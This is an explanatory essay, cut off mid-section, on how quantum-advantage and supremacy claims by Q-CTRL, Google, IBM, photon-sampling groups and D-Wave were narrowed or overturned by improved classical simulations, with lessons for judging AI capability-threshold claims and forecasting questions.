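# How claims that a capability threshold has been crossed get overturned, and what this means for AI forecasting

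## What a threshold claim says and the ways it can fail

On 6 May Q-CTRL (2026), an Australian company that makes software for quantum computers, announced that a quantum computer had simulated a chain of interacting electrons 3,000 times faster than the best conventional software. In August Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026) of the California Institute of Technology estimated in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation…'* that 120 rented graphics processors could compute the same results for about $30 in 161 seconds, compared with 166 seconds on the quantum chip.

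Q-CTRL's announcement was a threshold claim, a statement that a system has passed a named boundary. In quantum computing, the boundary is usually the limit of what ordinary, or "classical", computers can do. In AI, it may be the performance of human experts, or a level of ability that a developer has said requires stronger safeguards. Researchers have reversed, narrowed or disputed many of these claims, which is a problem for anyone forecasting when a machine will cross such a boundary or deciding how to respond to news that one has.

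A threshold claim has five parts, stated or not: a task, a standard of success, a competitor, the resources the competitor may use, and a date. To see how they apply in the Q-CTRL case, the reader needs some background on quantum computers.

### Qubits, circuits and memory

A qubit is a physical system with two levels, and measuring it gives 0 or 1. Before the measurement, two numbers called amplitudes describe it, one for each possible result. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of that result. Two qubits have four possible results (00, 01, 10 and 11) and so four amplitudes, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A quantum circuit is a list of operations, or gates, each typically acting on one or two qubits. The machine starts from a simple state, applies the gates in order and measures the qubits, which gives one string of 0s and 1s. Experimenters run the same circuit many times to estimate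 an average; Q-CTRL ran each of its circuits 20,000 times.

Classical simulation means reproducing a quantum computer's output on an ordinary computer. The most direct way is to store all 2ⁿ amplitudes of an n-qubit state in memory and update them gate by gate. At the usual precision, each amplitude takes 16 bytes, so 30 qubits require about 17 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. The 53 qubits in Google's 2019 experiment would require about 144 petabytes, roughly 8.4 million times as much.

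*The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy* (Calude and Calude, 2017) describes how the same arithmetic (268 megabytes for 24 qubits, 70 terabytes for 42) made the goal look simple at the time: a 50-qubit machine that could run Google's planned task would beat every other computer in existence. But a simulation doesn't have to store every amplitude. *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (Preskill, 2012) had already described a case that is easier to simulate, in which the qubits sit in a line and few gates act across any cut through it. The two sides of the cut then become only slightly entangled (entanglement is the quantum correlation between parts of a system), so the whole state has a short description.

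Programmers use this in a tensor network, which writes the computation as linked arrays of numbers that an ordinary computer multiplies together in a chosen order. The size of the links limits how much correlation the arrays can carry. Q-CTRL's experiment used 120 qubits, and the full list of amplitudes would fill about 2 × 10³⁷ bytes, far more than any computer can store. Ouyang and colleagues needed links of size only 32, because they were computing certain averages to within about 1% and not the full state. In October 2026 Nvidia reported simulating a 104-qubit processor on the European supercomputer JUPITER (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer*), although no machine could store 2¹⁰⁴ amplitudes either. A qubit count by itself is therefore poor evidence that classical computers cannot do the same computation.

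### The five parts, filled in

The technical paper behind the announcement is *Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (Hartnett, Najafi and colleagues, 2026). The Fermi–Hubbard model is a standard simplified description of electrons that hop between neighbouring sites and interact when two share a site.

| Part | Q-CTRL's claim |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Follow 7,260 averages over time on a 60-site chain: the electron density for each site and spin, and the correlation between every pair |
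| Standard of success | An error of about 1% against a classical reference, up to time 5.2 in the model's units |
| Competitor | The time-dependent variational principle (TDVP), a widely used tensor-network method, in the ITensor software package |
| Resources | One cloud machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory |
| Date | May 2026 |

Changing one row can change the result. The quantum chip needed 166 seconds, while Ouyang and colleagues needed about 54 minutes for the pair correlations on a single graphics processor, some twenty times as long. With 120 processors, their time falls to an estimated 161 seconds, nearly tying the chip. That estimate comes from the longest of 120 separate jobs, not from timing one combined run. But the chip's 166 seconds leaves out the extra circuits for correcting errors, which bring its time to 265 seconds.

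The standard for comparison can also change. Hagar complains in *The Currency Drift* that the field first compared how running time grows with problem size, then compared running times in seconds, and has lately started comparing energy use, so that a quantum machine can be slower than its rival and still be judged better.

*Quantum Computational Supremacy* (Harrow and Montanaro, 2018) gives a similar list for experiments: a well-defined task, a plausible quantum algorithm, the time and memory allowed to any classical competitor, an assumption from complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require) and, optionally, a way of checking the output. The list doesn't include a date, which hardly matters if the assumption is strong enough to rule out every fast classical algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026)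 requires, among other things, that no classical machine can solve the task "at the time", so the date matters a great deal under that definition.

### Two claims in one sentence

The sentence "our machine did X, which no ordinary computer can do" contains two claims. The first is a performance claim, that the system did the task to a stated standard. The second is a limit claim, that some competitor, or a whole class of them, cannot do the task within stated resources.

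Preskill's definition of quantum supremacy has the same two halves. He looked forward to an era when people would use controlled quantum systems to perform tasks "going beyond what can be achieved with ordinary digital computers". The definition doesn't specify a standard of success, resources or a date, and Preskill acknowledged that nobody could yet prove that classical computers fail at simulating quantum systems. Later papers filled some of these gaps. In *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019), the Google team required a task impractical for a supercomputer using "any known classical algorithm", and expected the frontier to move towards increasingly large problems.

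Many authors now prefer the term quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum computer does a defined task that no existing ordinary computer can do in practical time. Q-CTRL sets a lower standard for "practical quantum advantage", which it defines as beating the best available conventional alternative on a real-world problem of known commercial or scientific relevance. Q-CTRL also limited its claim to what is possible today, and acknowledged that specialised algorithms or better use of graphics processors might outperform the quantum computer.

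The two halves need different evidence. One can check a performance claim by examining what the machine produced. The limit claim is about programs that somebody else might run on a different machine, so the quantum computer's output cannot settle it. Aaronson and Chen (2016), in *Complexity-Theoretic Foundations of Quantum Supremacy Experiments*, called the milestone "essentially negative in character", since it amounts to the nonexistence of an efficient classical algorithm. Calude and Calude explain the difficulty in terms of bounds. Showing that a task takes at most a certain time (an upper bound) requires one method that works, while showing that it takes at least that long (a lower bound) requires ruling out every faster method, which is usually much harder. Harrow and Montanaro judged complexity theory to be extremely far from an unconditional proof of the kind that quantum supremacy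 would need.

Claimants instead offer theory and evidence that other people have tried and failed. When Algorithmiq, a quantum software company, announced a quantum advantage jointly with IBM on 30 July 2026, the partners pointed out that eight months after they released the problem, no classical method had reliably produced results across the full range they studied. By comparison, Q-CTRL's claim lasted about fifteen weeks. The strength of such evidence depends on who tried and how hard. The public Quantum Advantage Tracker, which features in IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, compares these claims with the best available classical methods, which at least gives people a reason to try.

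The same work can strengthen the performance claim and weaken the limit claim. In June a team led by Rausch, at the company Multiverse Computing, wrote an improved version of the TDVP method that ran on graphics processors. It confirmed the quantum chip's results over the whole experiment, including a stretch that Q-CTRL had been unable to check, and it cut the classical running time to about 100 minutes, or 36 times the chip's. Hartnett and colleagues welcomed this as a validation in a revision of their paper. It did validate the chip's accuracy, but it also reduced the claimed speedup by a factor of more than ten.

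### How claims come undone

In the June and August results, the competitor improved. New software, running on hardware that Q-CTRL had not used in its comparison, did the same task faster.

A threshold claim can also fail because the claimant measured the competitor badly. On the same 32 virtual processors, the ITensor package took over 160 hours and another package, TeNPy, took about 23, which is why the speedup fell from 3,000-fold in the first version of the paper to about 500-fold in the revised one. Hartnett and colleagues themselves say both packages had long been widely used in the field, so the correction did not require a new invention. The revised paper also covers a classical method that needs roughly 1,000 seconds to compute one average and could, given tens of thousands of processor cores, compute all 7,260 in parallel in the same time. Compared with that, the chip is only six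 times faster. Hartnett and colleagues kept TDVP as their baseline because it uses far less hardware. That is defensible, but most of the 500-fold speedup depends on this choice about resources.

A performance claim can fail because the measurement is wrong. After time 5.2, the chip's results diverged from those of Q-CTRL's best classical run, by about 4% at time 6, and the team could not tell which was right. Because the chip's results looked smooth, the team thought errors had probably not ruined them. The June check supported the chip's results, but it could have shown they were wrong. Contamination can cause a similar failure in AI scores. If test questions or answers were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memory.

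The task may also be narrower than the headline. Q-CTRL's headline promised a "3,000x Speedup in Materials Discovery for the Energy Sector", but the task was a one-dimensional textbook model. PostQuantum's *Q-CTRL Achieves Practical Quantum Advantage* (2026), an otherwise admiring commentary, objects that this model is a physics benchmark, not a materials engineering problem. That correction doesn't require a faster computer or change the measured running times. Rebuttals can also overreach by testing too narrow a task. A week after the announcement, Algorithmiq reproduced the chip's data for a single site on a laptop in two and a half minutes. According to PostQuantum, Q-CTRL replied that the chip's one run had covered all 120 combinations of site and spin, as well as more than 7,000 correlations.

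Finally, the claimant can withdraw the claim. Q-CTRL lowered its number but has kept its claim. In November 2026, three months after the Caltech paper, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Quantum Unicorn Q-CTRL Raises $290 Million, Says Quantum Advantage Is Here* that the company was still saying quantum advantage had arrived. The article is close to promotional, but it is adequate evidence of what the company says.

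### False, overtaken or unsettled

We cannot tell from a revision alone whether the original claim was wrong. It may have been false from the start, true when it was made but matched later, or never settled.

Q-CTRL's case has examples of each, depending on the wording. "3,000 times faster than the best classical tools" was false on 6 May, because TeNPy would have reduced the figure to about 500 on the same machine. "Faster than any software now available" looks true for May but, if one accepts the Caltech estimate, was no longer true by 17 August. Q-CTRL did not make the stronger claim that no classical computer existing in May could do the job in under three minutes, though a hasty reader might have inferred it from the headline. On the same estimate, that claim was false all along, because the graphics processors already existed and only the program was missing. A new algorithm therefore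 refutes a limit claim about all possible programs but only makes a claim about all known programs out of date.

Other disputes stay open because nobody has done the decisive check. As of mid-May, for example, Algorithmiq had published no quantitative error analysis of its laptop result, so outsiders could not tell whether the laptop had met the 1% standard even for the one site it covered.

None of this refutes the broader thesis that quantum computers pull further ahead of classical ones as problems grow. Aaronson and Chen note that no finite experiment could settle a claim about unlimited growth. Ouyang and colleagues beat only one experiment, on one list of averages, and do not themselves expect classical computers to simulate arbitrary quantum dynamics efficiently.

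### Benchmarks and forecasting questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare different systems, or one system with its successor. Whoever makes a claim based on a benchmark chooses the competitor, the resources and the date. If a developer announces that an AI model has reached human level on a benchmark, the competitor is a group of people, and their measured score is the human baseline. It therefore matters who those people were, how long they had and what they could look up.

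A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a stated date. Forecasters answer with probabilities, and the outcome is later judged yes or no under written rules called resolution criteria. Suppose somebody had asked in January 2026 whether Q-CTRL would demonstrate practical quantum advantage by the end of August. If the company's announcement is enough, the answer is yes, as of 6 May. If the result must still be unmatched on the closing date, the answer is probably no, provided the person resolving the question accepts an estimated running time and considers 120 graphics processors a fair comparison for one quantum chip.

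## The 2019 quantum supremacy claim and how it was matched

On 23 October 2019 Google announced that its quantum processor, Sycamore, had done in 200 seconds a computation that would take Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer, 10,000 years. *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (Martinis and Boixo, 2019), the announcement on Google's research blog, called this the first quantum computation that "cannot reasonably be emulated on a classical computer". Less than five years later, a cluster of 1,432 graphics processors (GPUs) matched Sycamore's score on the same task in less time than Sycamore had taken.

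### The sampling task

Sycamore has 54 qubits in a square grid. *NISQ Computers* (2023) notes that one malfunctioned, so the experiment used 53 qubits and the 86 couplers that switch the interactions between neighbours on and off. The task was random circuit sampling. The team picked a circuit at random, ran it many times and recorded the 53-bit string each run produced. The hardest circuits had 20 cycles, each a layer of one-qubit gates followed by a layer of two-qubit gates, for a total of 1,113 one-qubit and 430 two-qubit gates.

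An ideal quantum computer would return some strings more often than others, because interference makes them likelier. The pattern depends on the exact circuit, and a single error usually destroys it. With over 1,500 gates, errors were almost certain. The team estimated the fidelity of the final state, its closeness to the ideal one on a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.002. In effect, the chip returned random bits 998 times in 1,000 and a correct sample twice, with no way to tell which samples were correct.

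To find that faint signal, Google used the linear cross-entropy score, or XEB:

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x) over the strings returned) − 1

Here n is the number of qubits, and p(x) is the probability that an ideal machine would return the string x. Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give 00 with probability 2/3, 01 and 10 with probability 1/6 each, and 11 never.

- Coin flips return the four strings equally often, so the average of p(x) is 1/4 and the score is 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0.
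- A perfect device returns 00 two-thirds of the time. The average is (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2, and the score is 1.
- A device that works perfectly 0.2% of the time and otherwise flips coins scores 0.002.
- A program that prints 00 every time scores 4 × 2/3 − 1, or about 1.67.

With these probabilities, a perfect device scores exactly 1, the same as for large, deep random circuits. The program that prints only 00 scores higher without sampling anything, because XEB measures how likely the strings are, not whether they are varied or independent of one another.

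Estimating the score also takes a lot of data. When the fidelity is low, the standard error is about 1/√N for N strings. The chip produced a million strings in 200 seconds, enough to measure a score of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.001. Computing p(x) requires a classical simulation, so for the hardest circuits the team had to infer the score from similar circuits that were easier to simulate.

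### Where the 10,000 years came from

No supercomputer in 2019 had enough main memory for 2⁵³ amplitudes, so Google's best simulator for these circuits used a method that needs less memory, a descendant of an algorithm by Aaronson and Chen. It cuts the chip into two halves, each small enough to simulate directly. Simulating the halves separately is difficult because 35 two-qubit gates cross the cut in the 20-cycle circuit. The simulator writes each of these gates as a sum of terms that act on the halves separately, with four terms for 31 of the gates and two for the last four. It then picks one term for every crossing gate, simulates both halves, and adds up the results over every possible set of picks. Each set is called a path, and the circuit has 4³¹ × 2⁴ paths, about 7 × 10¹⁹.

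Simulating the circuit takes much less computation when the target fidelity is low. Different paths contribute almost unrelated pieces of the final state, so a simulator that adds up only a fraction F of them gets a state with a fidelity of about F. A target of 0.1% cuts the computation about a thousandfold, and Google's 0.2% cuts it about five hundredfold. Google's estimate of 10,000 years already includes this reduction. At full fidelity, it would be around 5 million years.

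According to Google's *Supplementary information*, the team divided the paths into 4³⁰ jobs (about 10¹⁸) and timed 1,000 of them, which took 246 seconds on average. Scaling up gave an estimate of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ core-hours, or $3.1 trillion at Google's own cloud prices. A hypothetical supercomputer with a million cores would need nearly 18,000 years, though the table of approximate run times lists 10,000. The same document says that merging certain gates could make the simulation 16 times faster, but the team had not implemented this, so the estimate was not a minimum even for Google's own method.

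Ten thousand years is about 3.2 × 10¹¹ seconds. Dividing by 200 gives a claimed speed-up of about 1.6 billion.

### IBM's disks

IBM replied the same week. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, pointed out that Summit also had 250 pebibytes of disk. At 8 bytes per amplitude, the whole 53-qubit state takes 64 pebibytes (72 petabytes), so it would fit on disk.

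Their plan divides the state into 256 slices, each small enough to fit in Summit's main memory. The program loads a slice from disk, applies every gate that acts entirely within it, writes it back and moves to the next. After all 256, it slices the state along different qubits so that the next gates act within the new slices. They estimated that simulating 20 cycles would take 2.55 days. Reading and writing the disk would take nearly three-quarters of that time, and the arithmetic only about four hours.

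If the classical computation takes 2.5 days, as IBM estimated, the speed-up falls to about 1,100. But Pednault and colleagues derived their estimate from published performance data and IBM's internal benchmarks, and they say that they did not carry out the computation. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that Google stood by its 10,000 years, while several experts thought IBM was probably right. IBM's *On “quantum supremacy”* called 2.5 days a "conservative, worst-case estimate". The proposed simulation would also have produced all 2⁵³ amplitudes at high fidelity, which is far more than the chip did.

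Google's estimate grows much faster with circuit depth than IBM's. Google's simulator needed an estimated 2 hours for 12 cycles, 4 years for 16 and 10,000 years for 20. IBM's plan needs 1.61 days for 14 cycles, 2.55 days for 20 and 6.45 days for 36, because each extra cycle adds only a few more gates to apply. Google had even switched to a type of two-qubit gate that multiplies the number of paths by four instead of two. Scott Aaronson's *Quantum supremacy*, a blog post from the day of the announcement, says the team did this purely to make classical simulation harder. The switch did not make simulation harder for IBM's disk-based method. Much of the 10,000-year estimate therefore came from how poorly one algorithm scaled on these particular circuits.

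The disk method predated Google's experiment. Pednault and colleagues credit the idea to a 2017 paper by Häner and Steiger, and IBM's group had already developed it further. Google's standard covered every known classical algorithm, so if IBM's arithmetic is right, Google misjudged what classical computers could do, and its 10,000-year figure was wrong when it was published.

### From single probabilities to a million samples

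The simulations that people actually ran used tensor networks, in which the order of multiplication can greatly change the amount of computation. For example, a column of 1,000 numbers, a row of 1,000 and another column of 1,000 can be multiplied in that sequence in two ways. Multiplying the first column by the row first produces a table of a million entries, and the whole job takes two million multiplications. Multiplying the row by the second column first produces a single number, and the whole job takes 2,000. A Sycamore circuit becomes a network of hundreds of arrays, and finding the best order for such a network is a very hard problem (NP-hard), so programmers search for a good order and stop when they have one. Any quoted amount of computation is therefore for the best order found so far.

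Google had considered tensor networks and, in the *Supplementary information*, judged them impractical for circuits of 16 or more cycles, partly because of the number of samples required. In its basic form, a tensor-network program computes the amplitude of one chosen string, which gives that string's probability. To produce samples, the program must also choose strings with the right frequencies. Johnnie Gray proposed a faster tensor-network method in 2019, but it had to start again for every independent sample, so Aaronson thought it uncompetitive for thousands or millions of samples.

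Leaving k of the output bits unspecified partly avoids this, because one calculation then gives the amplitudes of all 2ᵏ strings that share the remaining bits. Google's tensor-network program left six bits open, which gave 64 amplitudes at a time. *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (Feng Pan and Pan Zhang, March 2021) took this much further. Its method splits the network into two parts and gathers as many open qubits as it can handle in one of them, the "head", so people call it the big-head algorithm. On 60 GPUs, Pan and Zhang generated a million strings from the 53-qubit, 20-cycle circuit with an XEB of 0.739, hundreds of times Sycamore's.

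However, the million strings all had the same values in some positions. Aaronson's *Another axe swung at the Sycamore* described the result as a million correlated strings after a few days of computing. Sycamore's strings can differ in any of their 53 bits, so this was a different, easier task, although XEB cannot detect the difference. The result was strong evidence that the 10,000-year estimate was far too high, but it did not yet reproduce the experiment.

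In November 2021, Pan, Chen and Zhang produced uncorrelated samples from Sycamore's circuits at a target fidelity in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs (*Solving the sampling problem of the Sycamore quantum circuits*). *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of tensor-network simulation, puts the number of samples at one million. Sycamore produces that many in 200 seconds, so on these figures it was still about 270 times faster. The review also describes a run on a Sunway supercomputer that applied the big-head method to circuits with the same qubit count, depth and gates as Google's.

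### The run that beat the chip

*Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) reports that 1,432 GPUs produced three million uncorrelated samples with an XEB of 0.002 in 86.4 seconds. Sycamore takes 600 seconds to produce that many, so the classical machine was about seven times faster.

A low target saves a lot of work. The program split the network into 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) pieces that GPUs can process independently, but processed only 0.03% of them, or roughly 5,000. Each piece took eight GPUs 3.09 seconds. With 179 groups of eight, that comes to about 87 seconds, in line with the reported time. Processing every piece would have taken more than three days.

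But 0.03% of the pieces gives a fidelity of only about 0.0003, and the score was 0.002. The difference comes from selecting likely strings, a milder version of always printing 00. The program computed rough probabilities for three million sets of 1,024 strings and kept the three million strings that looked likeliest, one in every 1,024. In a deep random circuit, the fraction of strings whose probability exceeds t times the average is e⁻ᵗ, so the top 1/1,024 of strings would score ln 1,024, or about 6.9, if the program knew the probabilities exactly. A fidelity of 0.0003 reduces that score to about 0.002.

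So the run matched Sycamore's score at roughly a seventh of its fidelity. Matching the fidelity as well would require about 0.2% of the pieces and, by the same arithmetic, take around 580 seconds, about the same as the chip's 600. In either case, Sycamore no longer had an advantage in running time.

| Date | Source | Hardware | Time | Output | Status | Chip's speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
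| October 2019 | *Supplementary information* | One million processor cores | 10,000 years | 1 million samples | Estimate | 1.6 billion |
| October 2019 | Pednault and colleagues | Summit, with disk | 2.55 days | All 2⁵³ amplitudes | Estimate | 1,100 |
| March 2021 | Pan and Zhang | 60 GPUs | A few days | 1 million correlated strings | Completed run | Different task |
| November 2021 | Pan, Chen and Zhang | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | 1 million uncorrelated samples | Completed run | 270 |
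| June 2024 | *Leapfrogging Sycamore* | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 seconds | 3 million uncorrelated samples | Completed run | 0.14 |

### Best known cost and proved minimum cost

*Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) credits several groups with classical algorithms ten orders of magnitude faster than Google's. On the same hardware, an improvement of that size would cut Google's estimate of 10,000 years to about half a minute. The estimate could fall that far because it was based on the fastest method the team had considered, not on a proved minimum.

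The *Supplementary information* to Google's paper calls the classical cost "a moving target" and explains that the usual hardness proofs concern circuits that grow without limit, so they give no concrete minimum cost for a circuit with a fixed number of qubits and cycles. It does derive one bound for finite circuits. If a conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis holds, then for some circuits on n qubits, sampling with fidelity F takes at least roughly F × 2ⁿ steps.

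With 53 qubits and a fidelity of 0.002, the bound is about 1.8 × 10¹³ steps. At its benchmark speed of 148.6 petaflops (1.486 × 10¹⁷ operations per second), Summit would take about a tenth of a millisecond to perform that many operations. This crude comparison ignores the bound's lower-order terms, and the team left open whether any similar bound holds for random circuits like Google's. Still, even the most favourable reading of the theory did not rule out a classical computer more than a million times faster than Sycamore.

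### What the rebuttals refuted

The claim that Summit would need 10,000 years was false. Within days, IBM's estimate made this very likely, and the completed runs of 2021 put it beyond reasonable doubt. Summit had 4,608 nodes with six GPUs each, or over 27,000 GPUs, and the 2021 run on 512 GPUs used less than 2% as many. Even if those GPUs were considerably better than Summit's, the main thing missing in 2019 was the program.

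Whether Google achieved quantum supremacy in 2019 depends on the definition. IBM took Preskill's idea literally and argued that the threshold "has not been met", because a classical computer could do the task in 2.5 days. Aaronson replied that taking three minutes instead of 2.5 days is still a speed-up of about 1,200 times. He was not a neutral party, since he had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and co-invented the algorithm behind its estimate. He also compared elementary operations, about 5 × 10⁹ quantum gates against 2 × 10²⁰ classical steps, a factor of 40 billion. This comparison is less persuasive because it replaces running time, the measure in Google's headline claim, with one that makes the chip look much better.

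Aaronson's claims about the future were better supported. He compared quantum supremacy to eradicating measles, which people could achieve, lose for a while and achieve again. He also observed that IBM's method would run out of disk space at 55 qubits and need 33 Summit supercomputers at 60. In his view, all the known classical methods were brute force, and the computation they required still grew exponentially with the number of qubits. For the same reasons, Boaz Barak (2019) said in *Boaz’s inferior classical inferiority FAQ* that he would not be terribly surprised to see an actual classical simulation of Google's task, and one was achieved two years later. But he expected all current approaches to be hopelessly behind at around 100 qubits.

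Google had also predicted in print that its estimate would fall. Martinis's slides from a later talk, *Quantum Supremacy using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, quote the team's expectation that "lower simulation costs than reported here will eventually be achieved", but that larger quantum processors would consistently outpace them. The simulations of Sycamore confirm the first prediction, but testing the second requires later and larger experiments, such as the 56-qubit one in *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021). In its blog announcement, Google presented the 10,000 years as something the team had "determined" and did not warn that the estimate would fall.

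None of these simulations contradicted the performance claim, that Sycamore had sampled with a fidelity of about 0.2%. Other people attacked that claim, notably Gil Kalai, a long-standing sceptic of quantum computing, who argued that Google must have done the experiment wrong. He objected that the team had never computed the full set of output probabilities for a smaller circuit, and Aaronson answered that it had, in a 2018 paper. Kalai also suspected that the calibration depended on the circuit being run. Aaronson responded with an assurance from Martinis, which outsiders could not check. Better classical simulation helps Google here, because it lets other people compute the ideal probabilities for the hard circuits and score the strings the team posted online in 2019.

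## How much of a claim must a rebuttal reproduce?

The programs that overtook Sycamore ran Google's hardest circuit and matched Sycamore's score, which left little to argue about. Most rebuttals match only some of the inputs or measured quantities, and the two sides then disagree about whether the original claim has been overturned. This happened with photon experiments from 2020 onwards, with an IBM experiment in 2023, and most extensively with a claim by the quantum computing company D-Wave.

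### Photon experiments and loss

In December 2020 a group at the University of Science and Technology of China announced that its machine, Jiuzhang, had completed a task in 200 seconds that would take the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer about 2.5 billion years. The task, Gaussian boson sampling, uses light instead of qubits. The group sent 50 beams of squeezed light, in which photons come in pairs, through a network of beam splitters with 100 outputs, and recorded which outputs detected light, up to 76 at once. In the basic version of the task, the probability of a detection pattern depends on every way of grouping the detected photons into pairs. Four photons can pair up in 3 ways, and 76 photons in about 10⁵⁵. Known shortcuts avoid listing the pairings, but the computing time they need still grows exponentially with the number of photons.

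Losing photons makes the task easier to imitate, because it breaks up the pairs. Squeezing works by pushing one kind of fluctuation in the light below the level of empty space. Set that level to 1, and suppose a source gets down to s. If a fraction η of the light survives, the fluctuation rises to

v = ηs + (1 − η)

When half the light is lost, the fluctuation v can't fall below 0.5, however good the source is. Purely squeezed light contains (v + 1/v − 2)/4 photons on average, which is 0.125 when v is 0.5. The rest of the surviving light behaves like ordinary random light, which a classical program can generate with little computation. For example, if a source emits 4.5 photons on average and half are lost, about 2.3 reach the detectors, but the part that is hard to simulate contributes only about 0.11 photons.

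In 2023, two and a half years after Jiuzhang's debut, Changhun Oh and colleagues built a tensor-network program based on this split. The network represents only the small squeezed part, and the program adds the random light afterwards. For the largest photon experiments then published, their samples matched the ideal correlations better than the machines' samples did. They did not match the low-loss version of the task, and they had to rely on correlations as evidence because nobody can compare the full distributions at that size.

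The Chinese group responded in August 2025 with Jiuzhang 4.0, which has 1,024 squeezed sources and 8,176 outputs and detected up to 3,050 photons. Even if each source contributes little that is hard to simulate, a thousand of them can require very large links in the network. The group estimated that the El Capitan supercomputer would need more than 10⁴² years to build that network, while the machine produces a sample in 25.6 microseconds. This is good evidence that the new experiment is out of reach of the method that overturned the earlier claims, but weaker evidence about classical computers in general, because the earlier estimates of 2.5 billion years and Google's 10,000 years also applied only to particular methods.

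### IBM's 127-qubit experiment

In June 2023 IBM published an experiment on a 127-qubit chip that simulated a grid of interacting spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. The circuit alternately rotated every spin and let neighbours interact, with up to 60 layers of two-qubit gates, and the team measured averages such as the overall magnetisation. IBM claimed that the chip gave accurate averages at a scale beyond brute-force classical simulation, and called this evidence of "utility". It did not say how many years a classical computer would take.

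Rebuttals arrived before the end of the month. A group at the Flatiron Institute in New York used a tensor network shaped like the chip and a 1980s technique called belief propagation. Each array in the network sends its neighbours a summary of everything on its side of the link, and the program repeats this until the summaries stop changing. On a network without loops, the answer is exact. Around a loop, a summary can travel back to where it started, so the program counts some information twice. The shortest loops on IBM's chip pass through 12 qubits, and the correlations that mattered for the measured averages were weak enough that the double counting caused little error.

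In *Fast and converged classical simulations*, Begušić, Gray and Chan computed the same quantities more accurately than the quantum experiment and orders of magnitude faster. LaRose's *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) includes a simulation from September 2023 that took two seconds on a laptop.

These rebuttals matched almost everything IBM had measured. IBM's literal statement still survived, because all the fast methods were approximate and none stored the full 127-qubit state. The rebuttals defeated a stronger claim that many readers had taken from it. Scientific American's *Controversial ‘Quantum Advantage’ Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave* presents IBM's result as "a quantum advantage on a useful application", which is more than IBM had claimed.

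### D-Wave's claim

D-Wave makes quantum annealers, which gradually change the forces on all their qubits together instead of running gates one after another. The user sets the strength of the coupling between each pair of connected qubits. In this experiment, a strong sideways field first held every qubit in a superposition of up and down. Over 7 to 40 nanoseconds, the machine turned the field down and the couplings up, then read out whether each qubit was up or down. Because the couplings were random, no arrangement of the qubits could satisfy all of them, a situation physicists call a spin glass.

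King, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, ran this process on four kinds of lattice: square, cubic, diamond and "biclique", in which the spins form two groups and each spin is coupled to every spin in the other group. (In the cubic and biclique cases, a strongly coupled pair of qubits stood for each site.) The largest case had 567 qubits. Their main measure of accuracy was

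error = √[ Σ(c − c′)² / Σc′² ]

where c is the machine's average for the product of two spins (+1 if they agree, −1 if not), c′ is the correct value, and the sums run over all pairs. If the correct values for two pairs are 0.6 and 0.8, and the machine gives 0.6 and 0.7, the error is 10%.

The team could calculate the correct values only for small systems, using matrix product states, a type of tensor network whose arrays sit in a line. To describe a two- or three-dimensional lattice, the line has to wind through it, and the links must grow exponentially with the area of a cut through the lattice. For larger systems, the team checked a prediction from the physics of phase transitions. A quantity called the Binder cumulant, which requires correlations among four spins, should follow the same curve at every system size once the annealing time is rescaled by the right power of the size. The machine's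 results followed a single curve, with powers close to published values.

King and colleagues estimated the classical computing resources required by extrapolating the growth of those links. For the largest problems, they estimated millions of years per input on the Frontier supercomputer, more memory than its 700 petabytes of storage, and more electricity than the world uses in a year. They had also tried neural networks and two-dimensional tensor networks, but could extract a reliable growth rate only from matrix product states. Their estimates therefore apply only to that method, which is poorly suited to three-dimensional problems.

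### The replies from Lausanne and New York

Two replies appeared in March 2025, a year after the preprint and within days of the paper's publication in *Science*. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) used time-dependent variational Monte Carlo, which writes the quantum state as a formula with adjustable numbers for pairs and groups of four spins. At each time step, the program draws random spin arrangements from the formula and uses them to update the numbers. On diamond lattices of up to 128 spins, with 7-nanosecond anneals, Mauron and Carleo reported errors below 7% after a few days on at most four GPUs.

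For systems of more than 50 spins, Mauron and Carleo had no correct values to compare with, so they inferred the error from a linear relation between it and a quantity their program could compute about itself. King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), who include most of D-Wave's senior co-authors, object in their reply, *Comment on*, that the data would fit a quadratic or even an exponential curve equally well. They also object that Mauron and Carleo picked the sparsest lattice and the shortest anneal, where correlations have little time to spread. Both objections seem factually right to me, though neither makes the 128-spin result implausible.

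The Flatiron group went further in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025), using a tensor network with the same shape as each lattice. They simulated the anneal with belief propagation, which takes little computation, then measured the final state with more accurate methods that correct for loops. Their errors were lower than the annealer's on the square and diamond lattices and about the same on the cubic one. For a fixed annealing time, the computation required grew only in proportion to the number of qubits.

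The version of this work that *Science* published on 21 May 2026 added results for large diamond lattices. On a 192-qubit diamond lattice, too large for matrix product states, Tindall and colleagues enlarged the links and included longer loops until all 18,336 pair correlations changed by only about 2%. The Simons Foundation (2026), the institute's parent body, announced the paper under the headline *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions*. The paper concludes more mildly that tensor networks are far more capable of such simulations than people had expected.

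### What D-Wave says is missing

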